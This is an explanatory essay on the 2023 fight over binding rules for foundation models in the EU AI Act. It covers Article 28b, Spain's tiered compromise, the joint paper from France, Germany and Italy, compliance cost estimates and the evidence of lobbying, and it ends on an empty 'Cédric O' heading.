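# The 2023 dispute between the Future of Life Institute, Big Tech and Mistral AI over foundation models in the EU AI Act

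## The AI Act and the plan to regulate foundation models, up to October 2023

In November 2023, with negotiators close to finishing the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy asked that foundation models stay under codes of conduct instead of binding rules. These are AI models trained on broad data, and companies can adapt them to many tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the request on lobbying by US technology companies and two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Mistral answered that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models beneath them.

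By then rules for such models had been in the drafts for about eighteen months, and the three governments had supported an early version.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, each work out their own version. According to the European Parliament's guide to the procedure, both must approve an identical text before it can become law.

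The Parliament and the Council mostly agree on the text of a law in trilogues, which are closed meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's. The EU treaties don't mention trilogues, but 973 took place between 2019 and 2024, according to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025). The rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads the Parliament's team, which works from a mandate. The government holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates for the member states, and Spain held it in the second half of 2023. Everyone works from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for compromise wording. Staff handle technical points between the political meetings. The Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss, but its team must report back to the committee in charge.

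A trilogue deal is provisional until the Council and the full Parliament vote on it. Members of the Parliament can still table amendments at that stage, but any that passes reopens negotiations with the Council, so they have a strong reason to leave the text alone. The Council presidency needs the support of a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them and can block a law with any fourth country.

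### A law about uses, and a recruitment tool

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal classified AI by its intended use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, and leave most others almost unregulated. The high-risk list included AI for recruitment, particularly for "screening or filtering applications" (quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, 2021).

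Suppose a firm of ten people sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm did not train the language model inside the tool, but pays a much larger company for access to it. An employer buys the tool to draw up shortlists. Under the Act, the small firm is the *provider* of the tool, because it develops the tool and puts it on the market. The employer is the *deployer* ("user" in the Commission's draft), because it uses the tool in its own work.

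Under the 2021 proposal, the small firm would have most of the obligations. It would have to run a quality management system, write technical documentation, put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it, and correct or withdraw it if it broke the rules. It would also have to design the tool so that a person could understand its limits and stop it. The employer would have to follow the instructions, monitor the results, keep logs, and suspend the tool if it became dangerous. The company that trained the model would have no obligations, since it had not put a recruitment system on the market. The Commission had classified AI systems by use, and the model had no fixed use.

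Rules on uses deal well enough with harm that comes from the application, such as when the small firm tells its tool to favour applicants who live near the office. But the model itself might rate people with foreign-sounding names lower because of patterns in its training data. The small firm could measure the effect and try to filter it out, but it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported rules for model developers, argued that without them small companies would have to repair flaws built into a model from the start, and that some would be unable to.

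### The Council's text of 2022

The Council was the first to address the gap. In late 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an article on "general purpose AI" that mostly confirmed the exemption. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts that duties would arise only once somebody put such a system on the market for a use the Act covered. The French presidency reversed this approach in May 2022, when it circulated the first serious draft of rules for general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022). The draft added a separate title for general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, and applied certain duties to any such system that others might use for high-risk purposes.

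The Czech presidency completed the compromise, which is set out in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only through an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission would adopt after consulting and studying the likely effects. The member states kept "the final say" over that act. For the recruitment tool, this meant that the company behind the model would have some obligations, but the small firm could not yet know what they would be. The member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send the text to ministers, who adopted it on 6 December.

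OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two dates, on 30 November.

### ChatGPT and Article 28b

The Parliament was still debating its position when ChatGPT was released. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any AI that produces complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to *Byte by byte*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of lobbying on the Act. The objection is fair, because the same chatbot can be used to rank job applicants or to write birthday poems.

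The Parliament dropped the idea and created a new category instead. It borrowed the term "foundation model" from a Stanford University paper and set duties for these models that applied regardless of how they were used. It adopted the text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

The new duties were in Article 28b. Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, a provider of a foundation model would have to do the following before releasing it:

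- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved in the evaluation;
- follow standards on energy use, once these existed;
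- write technical documentation and usable instructions for the companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

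Article 28b also covered foundation models released under free and open-source licences, although the Parliament had exempted some other open-source AI components elsewhere in the Act. This mattered a good deal to a company like Mistral, which released its first model for free.

The small firm would gain two further protections. A company whose model sat directly inside a high-risk system would have to give the system's provider the information and technical help needed to comply. Unfair contract terms that a larger supplier imposed on a small company, such as one excluding the supplier's liability for gross negligence, would not bind the small company.

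| | If the law regulates only uses | If it regulates models too (Parliament's text, June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | No duties under the Act; only what its contract with the small firm contains | Risk assessment, data checks, testing, documentation and registration, plus help for the small firm |
| Small firm selling the recruitment tool | All the duties of a high-risk provider, even where the flaw came with the model | The same duties, but with documentation and help from the model's provider |
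| Employer using the tool | Follow instructions, monitor results, keep logs, report problems | Much the same, with competent and trained staff to oversee the tool |

Article 28b therefore did not take the recruitment tool off the small firm's hands. It added a second responsible company further up the chain.

Digital rights campaigners thought the Parliament had done too little. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that its position was much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems. Providers thought it had gone too far. A Stanford study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites found that providers largely failed to meet the draft requirements and scored especially low on copyrighted data and energy use. This suggests that the duties would have changed what companies did, but also that complying would have been a burden.

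### The letter from 150 companies

At the end of June 2023, about 150 European companies published an open letter against the Parliament's text. Airbus chairman René Obermann, investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, initiated the letter. The signatories wrote that companies developing and implementing foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". They predicted a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

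That complaint is easier to follow about *developing* models than about *implementing* them. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's analysis, points out that Article 28b put its duties on the providers of foundation models and not on the companies using them. The exception was a company that specialised a foundation model into a generative system, which would owe the generative duties as well. If the small firm retrained its model to write rejection letters, it might therefore have to summarise training data it had never seen. But under Article 28b, an ordinary customer of a model company would get more information and have no new paperwork to do.

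### The parties in autumn 2023

**The Future of Life Institute.** Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a far larger sum in 2021. In 2023 FLI was best known for its open letter that March, which called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

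The Future of Life Institute's work on the AI Act began earlier. In May 2022, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed that the Act cover general-purpose systems by default. FLI wanted the makers of these systems to assess foreseeable misuse and pass an outside conformity assessment before release, which is more than the Parliament later asked for. It argued, without invoking human extinction, that one flaw in a widely used model would spread to every product built on it. It also argued that without duties on the makers, "almost exclusively" US and Chinese multinationals, the cost of compliance would fall on small European firms. FLI and the 150 companies both claimed to be protecting European business, but FLI had in mind companies like the one with the recruitment tool, while the strongest case in the companies' letter was for those that wanted to train models themselves.

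Three French researchers who had worked at Meta and Google founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. It raised €105 million within weeks, and its major investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It had about twenty staff. In September 2023 it released its first model, which anyone could download. The French government hoped that Mistral would produce a European answer to ChatGPT, but Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Corporate Europe Observatory that European applications built on American models were far more likely. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, Mistral "loudly raised concerns about the compliance burden" of the Act.

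Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of large language models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had earlier sold a company to Apple and worked there. In autumn 2023 Aleph Alpha secured funding commitments of $500 million, mainly from German industry, including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise also took part. Aleph Alpha had goodwill in the German government too. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, told a meeting of French, Italian and German officials and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

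### The tiers of October 2023

When the trilogues reached foundation models, the Council's text postponed the details and the Parliament's applied to every model. As a compromise, the Commission suggested asking all developers for good practice such as documentation and testing, and asking more of those whose models had a significant impact. A Commission source said size "could be a criterion", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models*. The Commission planned to present the idea to member states on 6 October.

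Spain worked this into a fuller plan for the trilogue of 24 October. The best description comes from critics of it, in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed. The plan had three tiers:

- Providers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, run benchmark tests, and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
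- Providers of "very capable" models would owe more, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The amount of computation used in training, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), would decide which models counted.
- Widely used general-purpose systems would form a third group, which the negotiators would define by numbers of business or retail users.

Corporate Europe Observatory adds that regular checks by independent auditors were under consideration for the most advanced models, and that providers would have to respect EU copyright law.

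The heavier duties would fall mostly on companies from outside Europe, because few companies could pay for the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and in 2023 nearly all of those were American. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counted roughly ten providers in the "very capable" group, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Taylor Wessing also expected the stricter rules to affect mostly non-European providers. If the small recruitment firm built on OpenAI's largest model, OpenAI would have to do the extra testing. If it built on Mistral's first model, Mistral would probably have to provide little beyond documentation and basic tests. The firm's own duties would be the same either way, but it would get less help from the smaller supplier, even though a biased ranking does the same damage to a job applicant whichever model produced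 it.

The European AI Forum and its co-signatories objected to the FLOP threshold. They argued that computing power had no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed number would soon be out of date, and that companies could easily get round it. The second argument is strong, but the first goes too far, since models trained with more computation do tend to be more capable, even if capability is only loosely linked to danger. As a possible compromise, they accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, along with cooperation with the authorities. Providers who published their models and the documentation on their risks would have no further duties, while those who kept their models closed would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. In late October 2023, Aleph Alpha had therefore put its name to binding duties on models. It disagreed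 with the Spanish plan about which models should face stricter rules and how much paperwork to require.

When the negotiators met on the evening of 24 October, they settled how to classify high-risk uses. They also developed general guidance for the more powerful foundation models, according to *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Parliament had given up on treating all models equally, and the tiered approach looked close to agreed, though nobody had fixed the threshold or the final wording. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that both sides hoped to finish at the next trilogue, which they set for 6 December.

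## November 2023: France, Germany and Italy reject rules for models

The October compromise lasted about two weeks. France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models on 9 November, in the Council's telecoms working party, where national officials prepare the member states' position. The next day, the Parliament's negotiators left a technical meeting early because the three largest member states no longer accepted the tiered approach that the negotiators had come to discuss. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), France had led the opposition and then won German and Italian support, which put the entire law at risk.

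On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, suggested that the negotiators could resolve the dispute by leaving foundation models out of the text and handing them to a future EU body on AI and to implementing acts. This would have brought the text close to the Council's 2022 version, and Benifei said he did not want it, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Three days later, the three governments circulated their joint paper.

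### What the three governments proposed

The governments of Italy, France and Germany (2023) wrote in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They would accept rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, finished products with many uses, but not for the models inside them. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

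For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct":

- Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model. It would describe how the model works and what its limits are, with details such as its number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), its intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. This was the only element that the governments called mandatory.
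- The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had drawn up in their "Hiroshima process".
- An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.
- There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after analysing the failures and assessing the impact.

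The governments did not want "un-tested norms" in the law, and they wanted European companies to be able to compete. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

The three governments rejected a two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Euronews, reports the concern that if the rules bound only the large, mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. This concern is odd for governments that wanted to protect European start-ups, because the tiers would have spared those companies the heaviest duties. A business customer may well prefer a supplier that meets a legal standard, but a small provider could choose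 to meet it anyway. The governments may also have been thinking ahead, since a European competitor to ChatGPT would probably need a model large enough to fall under the stricter rules.

Under the joint paper, the ten-person firm with the recruitment tool would get a model card. If the bias results on the card were wrong, the firm could complain to the governance body. The firm would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider, while the model's developer would face no penalty, at least at first.

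"This is a declaration of war," an official of the Parliament told Euractiv. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had opposed treating chatbots as high-risk in March, also rejected the paper. According to Meyer, he wrote that the rules the Parliament wanted, on transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing, were the minimum any self-regulation would need. Voss understated the gap between the Parliament and the governments. The governments' model cards included transparency and security, but Article 28b was binding and also required data checks and independent experts.

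### Engines, programming languages and models

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued against model rules more sharply than the governments did. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine, which he said nobody could regulate "devoid of usage", and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but the answer is to ban malware and strengthen networks, not to regulate C. He considered a language model a more abstract tool for programming computers and thought nothing in its behaviour justified treating it differently.

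The engine was a poor example, because EU law regulates some engines separately from the machines they power. A company that makes engines for excavators or generators must get type approval for their emissions before selling them. Those emissions depend mostly on the manufacturer, and the buyer can do little to change them.

C is a better comparison because it is also a general-purpose tool. But a C program does what its programmer wrote, mistakes included, whereas a recruitment tool can mark down foreign-sounding names without anyone having programmed it to. The Future of Life Institute argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that choices about data and design "fundamentally shape safety and performance throughout the lifecycle". Companies further down the chain would still have to manage the risks of their own uses, but they could not control the training data or do all the necessary testing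 at the application level.

FLI added that biased training data would increase discriminatory outputs "irrespective of what product developers do". That is too strong, because the small firm could remove names from applications before giving them to the model, though it would have more trouble with subtler clues, such as a school or a sports club.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents some 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, had earlier questioned whether such firms could meet the Act's high-risk requirements. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* pointed out that a company that rents access to a model cannot see the source data, write the full technical documentation, build accuracy into the system or guarantee that the model's developer managed risk and quality properly.

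In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 representatives of the digital industry asked for an Act that would let companies divide responsibilities along the value chain among themselves. Stanford CRFM was sceptical because model providers often have much more bargaining power than their customers.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected that a model provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications others build on its model. This is true, but Article 28b covered only "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

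FLI also argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or weapons, or for spreading pathogens. If somebody asks a downloaded model directly for such instructions, a law on uses may have no application to regulate. Mensch's answer was to ban the malware, but that ban would apply only after somebody had made it. FLI's page gives no evidence of how much the models of 2023 added to what a determined person could find elsewhere. The argument about bias was stronger, since it applied to ordinary products already on sale.

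### Codes, model cards and the word "entirely"

FLI objected to codes of conduct mainly because companies can interpret them selectively or ignore them. It cited X, formerly Twitter, which the Commission could not stop from leaving the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. X was still subject to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. No comparable law on models would have applied to a developer that ignored the code on foundation models.

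The three governments offered more than a code of conduct. Bad publicity from the governance body might have worried a developer that sold to banks or hospitals. But the EU could have imposed a sanction only after other companies or officials had observed and reported repeated breaches, the developer had failed to correct them, and the EU had studied the problem and designed a penalty. By then, the model would probably have been obsolete.

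In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) dismissed the plan as a declaration of ethical principles with "no external check". That is unfair, because the governance body could have checked the model cards. Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory without any means of enforcing it, a question to which the joint paper has no good answer.

FLI said model cards brought "nothing new to the table". Google researchers had introduced them in 2019, and many developers already filled them in, without outside verification. The governments would have agreed that the cards were familiar, since they wanted to base them on existing best practice. Compulsory cards would still have had some value, because Stanford CRFM pointed to evidence that developers were becoming less open. But the small firm would mostly learn from a card what the developer had chosen to measure. FLI preferred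 the Parliament's documentation, which included data sources, foreseeable risks, training resources and test results. FLI's list of what the Parliament would add includes trivial items such as the provider's name and contact information, but the other differences are substantial.

FLI wrote that the three governments had proposed "exempting foundation models from regulation entirely". DigitalEurope, which supported the governments, described the same move as limiting the rules to "transparency standards". Whether FLI's description was fair depends largely on what the governments meant by "mandatory", which they left vague. They wanted a card for "each foundation model" but did not say what would legally oblige a developer to publish one, and they referred to Article 69 of the draft, which covered voluntary codes. Reuters understood the commitments to be voluntary but binding on companies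 that signed up, as Euronews reported.

If Reuters was right, a developer that refused to sign would have had no duties for its model under the Act, and "entirely" was close to accurate. If model cards were compulsory for everyone, FLI was wrong, although nobody could have fined a developer for leaving one out. In either case, "entirely" ignores the governance body, the possible later sanctions and the rules for general-purpose systems. "Exempting foundation models from enforceable rules, at least at first" would have been fair. FLI did discuss the codes and model cards further down the same page.

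### What the rules would cost a start-up

DigitalEurope warned against regulating Europe's new model developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". The only compliance cost in its statement is well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees that puts one AI product on the market. This estimate covers the Act's rules on products, which the three governments wanted to keep, so it is relevant to companies like the recruitment firm but has very little bearing on Mistral.

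Allied for Startups (2023), a lobby group, argued that model rules would create legal uncertainty because a general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose from which start-ups could judge whether it was risky. But Article 28b did not require this judgment, since it applied whatever the model's purpose.

An estimate for Article 28b itself came from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It put the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For the smallest model it considered, one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the calculation was as follows:

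- Five additional staff would spend three months on internal evaluations, at San Francisco salaries, for €362,500.
- Outside evaluators would cost about €101,000, at $3,000 a day each for ten days, plus fees, the developer's own support staff and a 10% chance of having to repeat the evaluation.
- Technical documentation and a quality management system would cost €360,000, based on the Commission's figures for high-risk systems.

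This comes to about €820,000. The table adds up the same items for larger models.

| Computation used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of complying with Article 28b | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | €457 million | About €1.0 million | 0.22% |
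| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the investment grows more than thirtyfold while the compliance cost less than doubles, so compliance cost as a share of investment rises quickly as models get smaller. A developer that spent €5 million on a model and had the same compliance bill would pay an extra 16%. The Future Society named six companies with models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and none was European, so the "about 1%" figure does not directly describe the companies the three governments wanted to protect.

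The assumptions about investment also keep the percentages low. The Future Society assumed that developers would buy their chips instead of renting them, and included €41 million for a year's labour at every size of model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs, although Mistral had only about twenty employees. Other assumptions raise the percentages. The estimate uses San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones, and adds an evaluation team on top of the testing that developers already do. It does not include the cost of summarising copyrighted training data or of delaying a release. In the same document, The Future Society recommended stricter rules than those under negotiation.

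Even so, €820,000 is less than 1% of the €105 million that Mistral had raised by the summer of 2023. Mistral would have had to pay it again for each new model, which would have been a burden, but one it could afford. The same cost could have put a university laboratory or a volunteer project in serious trouble.

Stanford CRFM assessed a lighter set of duties, a list of disclosures for all foundation models, and judged that each disclosure would involve "minimal" or "some" cost, excluding the cost of legal staff. It could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties it proposed for high-impact models, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. It also asked developers who complained about costs to say which items were especially onerous.

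Some founders worried more about delay than cost. Martin Ragan, whose Slovak start-up Cequence.io sells a chatbot that searches contracts, said in *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (Bathke, 2023) that an American competitor could copy an idea and reach the market while a European company waited for regulators to approve its model. Article 28b did not require a regulator's approval, and an American company selling in Europe would have had the same duties. But several months of evaluation could still delay a release, which The Future Society's percentages do not measure.

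The DIGITAL SME Alliance had a more mixed position than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested. FLI's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* listed the alliance among the opponents of the three governments. The alliance did want large providers to undergo outside assessment, so that compliance would happen "at the source", according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023). But its statement *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* also welcomed deregulation for models from start-ups and medium-sized companies. The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, wanted rules only for models that "dominate the market". The alliance proposed identifying these models by computing power and by the number of end users and business users.

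This was close to the Spanish plan, and it would have protected both the recruitment firm and a young model developer. The Mozilla Foundation similarly suggested waiving certain duties for small companies and non-profits that released open-source models. The cost to start-ups was a good argument against applying Article 28b to everyone, but it gave little support to the joint paper, because France, Germany and Italy had turned down the tiers that would have reduced that cost.

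Estimates of the burden have continued to mix up the two kinds of rules. Sifted later reported a study by the German AI Association and the investment firm General Catalyst that put the cost of AI compliance in general at €200,000 a year for a start-up. On the other side, Risto Uuk, FLI's head of EU policy, and Sten Tamkivi, a start-up investor, argued in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025) that bureaucracy unrelated to the AI rules was holding start-ups back.

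### Experts and the public

On 26 November Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, wrote to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. It argued that companies left to regulate themselves might put profits before public safety (Davies, 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*). Two days later a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. They warned that if the Act no longer covered foundation models, a weakened or failed law would be a "historic failure", as Bareis quotes them.

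Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, as reported in Table.Media's *Data protection authorities call for regulation of basic models* (2023). Among German business groups, Bitkom backed the joint paper, while DIHK, the association of chambers of commerce, wanted a moderate approach in which the G7 code would not replace important transparency requirements for models.

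FLI also wrote in its newsletter that the three governments' position went against "over 80% of the European public polled". The figure comes from a YouGov survey for Control AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to Control AI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), YouGov questioned 1,095 adults in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,110 in Spain and 1,052 in Italy online between 21 and 28 November, and weighted the results to represent each country's adults.

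According to Control AI's summary of the question, over 80% of respondents in each country believed the Act should hold the creators of AI models "either wholly or partially responsible for harms" resulting from them. That question is about liability, so somebody could agree and still prefer codes of conduct to compulsory testing. FLI could have cited the same survey's more relevant finding that over two thirds of respondents in each country wanted the Act to make developers prove that their foundation models were safe.

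Neither result shows how people would weigh safety against possible losses to European companies. YouGov asked about something closer to that choice in seven EU countries in 2025, and between 55% and 73% of respondents in each country said effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI development.

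## The accusation of lobbying and the evidence for it

In its November newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the position of France, Germany and Italy reflected "two years of intense lobbying by major American tech companies". It said these companies wanted to hollow out the Act to protect their profits and market dominance, and that German and French AI companies had joined in because they also wanted to avoid regulation. The newsletter named no meetings or documents. Tegmark also spoke to the news site TechCrunch about the threat regulatory capture posed to the Act.

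The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used the same term in *Crisis point in AI?* when the talks broke down, though he called the Act only "potentially" a victim of it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials adopt the industry's view of a problem without noticing, or leave government for a job in the industry. Showing that it happened here would require evidence that the companies had access to the three governments, that the governments adopted the companies' position, and that they would have decided differently without the lobbying. The last of these is by far the hardest to prove, and access is the easiest.

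### Who met whom

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12, and academics had one. Google alone had 10 with commissioners and their staff.

For the Parliament, the group used records that the website Parltrack had collected by 12 October 2023. It searched the meeting descriptions for references to AI in any language and classified the lobbyists using public information. Members had reported 277 meetings on AI that year, of which 185, or two thirds, were with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. The busiest month was March, when the two lead negotiators proposed treating ChatGPT as high-risk.

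Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share of the Commission's high-level meetings in 2023 at 78%, compared with 87% in its first count. It did not explain the difference, but the later figure may include the last weeks of the year.

Industry had far more access than anyone else in Brussels. But the counts include meetings on any aspect of AI, and "industry" is a broad category. A meeting with the DIGITAL SME Alliance, which wanted rules for dominant models, would count the same as one with Google. The counts also leave out the national governments, where the reversal happened. The Parliament still insisted on binding rules after all those meetings with companies.

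The German AI company Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. Few companies of that size could have had this access, although a government that wanted a German AI industry had good reason to invite the country's best-known developer.

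Corporate Europe Observatory gives no similar count for France, but it reports that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after the company was founded. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life, the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

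### What the companies asked for

According to the minutes of a meeting with the Commission in March 2023, Microsoft called for regulation of "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Eight months later, the three governments wrote that the Act regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The wording is very similar, but it also describes how the Commission had designed the law in 2021, so anyone who preferred the original proposal might have used similar words.

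The companies' positions differed more than FLI's account suggests, and some changed during the autumn. The table draws on papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, on Aleph Alpha lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, and on the European AI Forum statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed.

| | Models in general | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
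| Microsoft | In October, no rules for less capable models | In October, accepted rules |
| Google | In September, no rules for less capable models | In September, rules only where the models had high-risk uses; in October, asked negotiators to reject the special tier |
| Aleph Alpha | No rules for models, according to its lobbying papers; in late October, documentation and internal testing for all | In late October, opposed a threshold based on computing power |
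| Joint paper | Model cards and codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | No separate tier |

Microsoft's October position was therefore compatible with the upper part of the Spanish plan, which the three governments refused. The joint paper was closer to Google's October position and to Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers. Aleph Alpha seems to have asked for less regulation in private than it accepted in public, unless its position changed.

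Much of the American companies' lobbying concerned the details of Article 28b. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts, and both Microsoft and Google opposed the summary of copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page version of the negotiators' four-column document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the compromise. The US government also circulated suggestions in August, including one that the experts checking models need only be "sufficiently" independent. The joint paper would have dropped Article 28b, making most of this lobbying unnecessary.

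Corporate Europe Observatory also accused Microsoft of having inside knowledge of the negotiations. Microsoft had revised its position on 13 October to focus on the most capable models, four days before the press reported the tiered approach. This is weak evidence, because Open Future had already described the Commission's two-tier compromise. Microsoft may well have had good sources, but it could also have learned of the compromise from public reports.

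### Whether the lobbying changed the outcome

France's change of position is the best reason to suspect that lobbying worked. France had drafted rules for general-purpose AI eighteen months before it led the opposition, and Mistral was founded in between. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, with Cédric O in charge of EU relations.

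But in the same period, France had gained an AI company worth protecting. A government that cared about industrial policy might have changed its position without anyone at Mistral asking. Meyer thought French and German motives were probably "a lot closer to home" than a wish to help American companies. The German economy ministry was also interested in AI before the twelve meetings. An internal memo in April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because of the media coverage.

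Italy's position is harder to explain by regulatory capture, because neither FLI nor Corporate Europe Observatory named an Italian company that had persuaded the government.

Habeck may have had his own industrial policy reasons for wanting a German AI industry and still relied on Andrulis to tell him what it needed. A minister who shares a company's goal will more easily believe what it says about how to reach it. Aleph Alpha's papers, the twelve meetings and the German government's later position make some influence likely. But none of the published documents shows a minister changing position because of what a company said. Polu also did not specify which announcement he meant.

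Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". It cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end. If so, FLI had the emphasis wrong. American companies had lobbied for years and stood to gain from the joint paper, but there is better evidence that the two European start-ups influenced the three governments in the autumn of 2023.

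The companies' satisfaction with the final law is limited evidence that their lobbying succeeded. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said it was "fine". VentureBeat wrote in *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* that Mistral's lobbying seemed to have succeeded. But the December agreement contained binding duties for models, which the three governments had tried to keep out.

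Mensch himself thinks European companies have little lobbying power. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He said that American companies had many more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral did, and that the American companies won. FLI could have said the same, but Mensch drew the opposite conclusion, that every new rule gives companies with large lobbying teams something else to influence in their favour.

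### Cédric O

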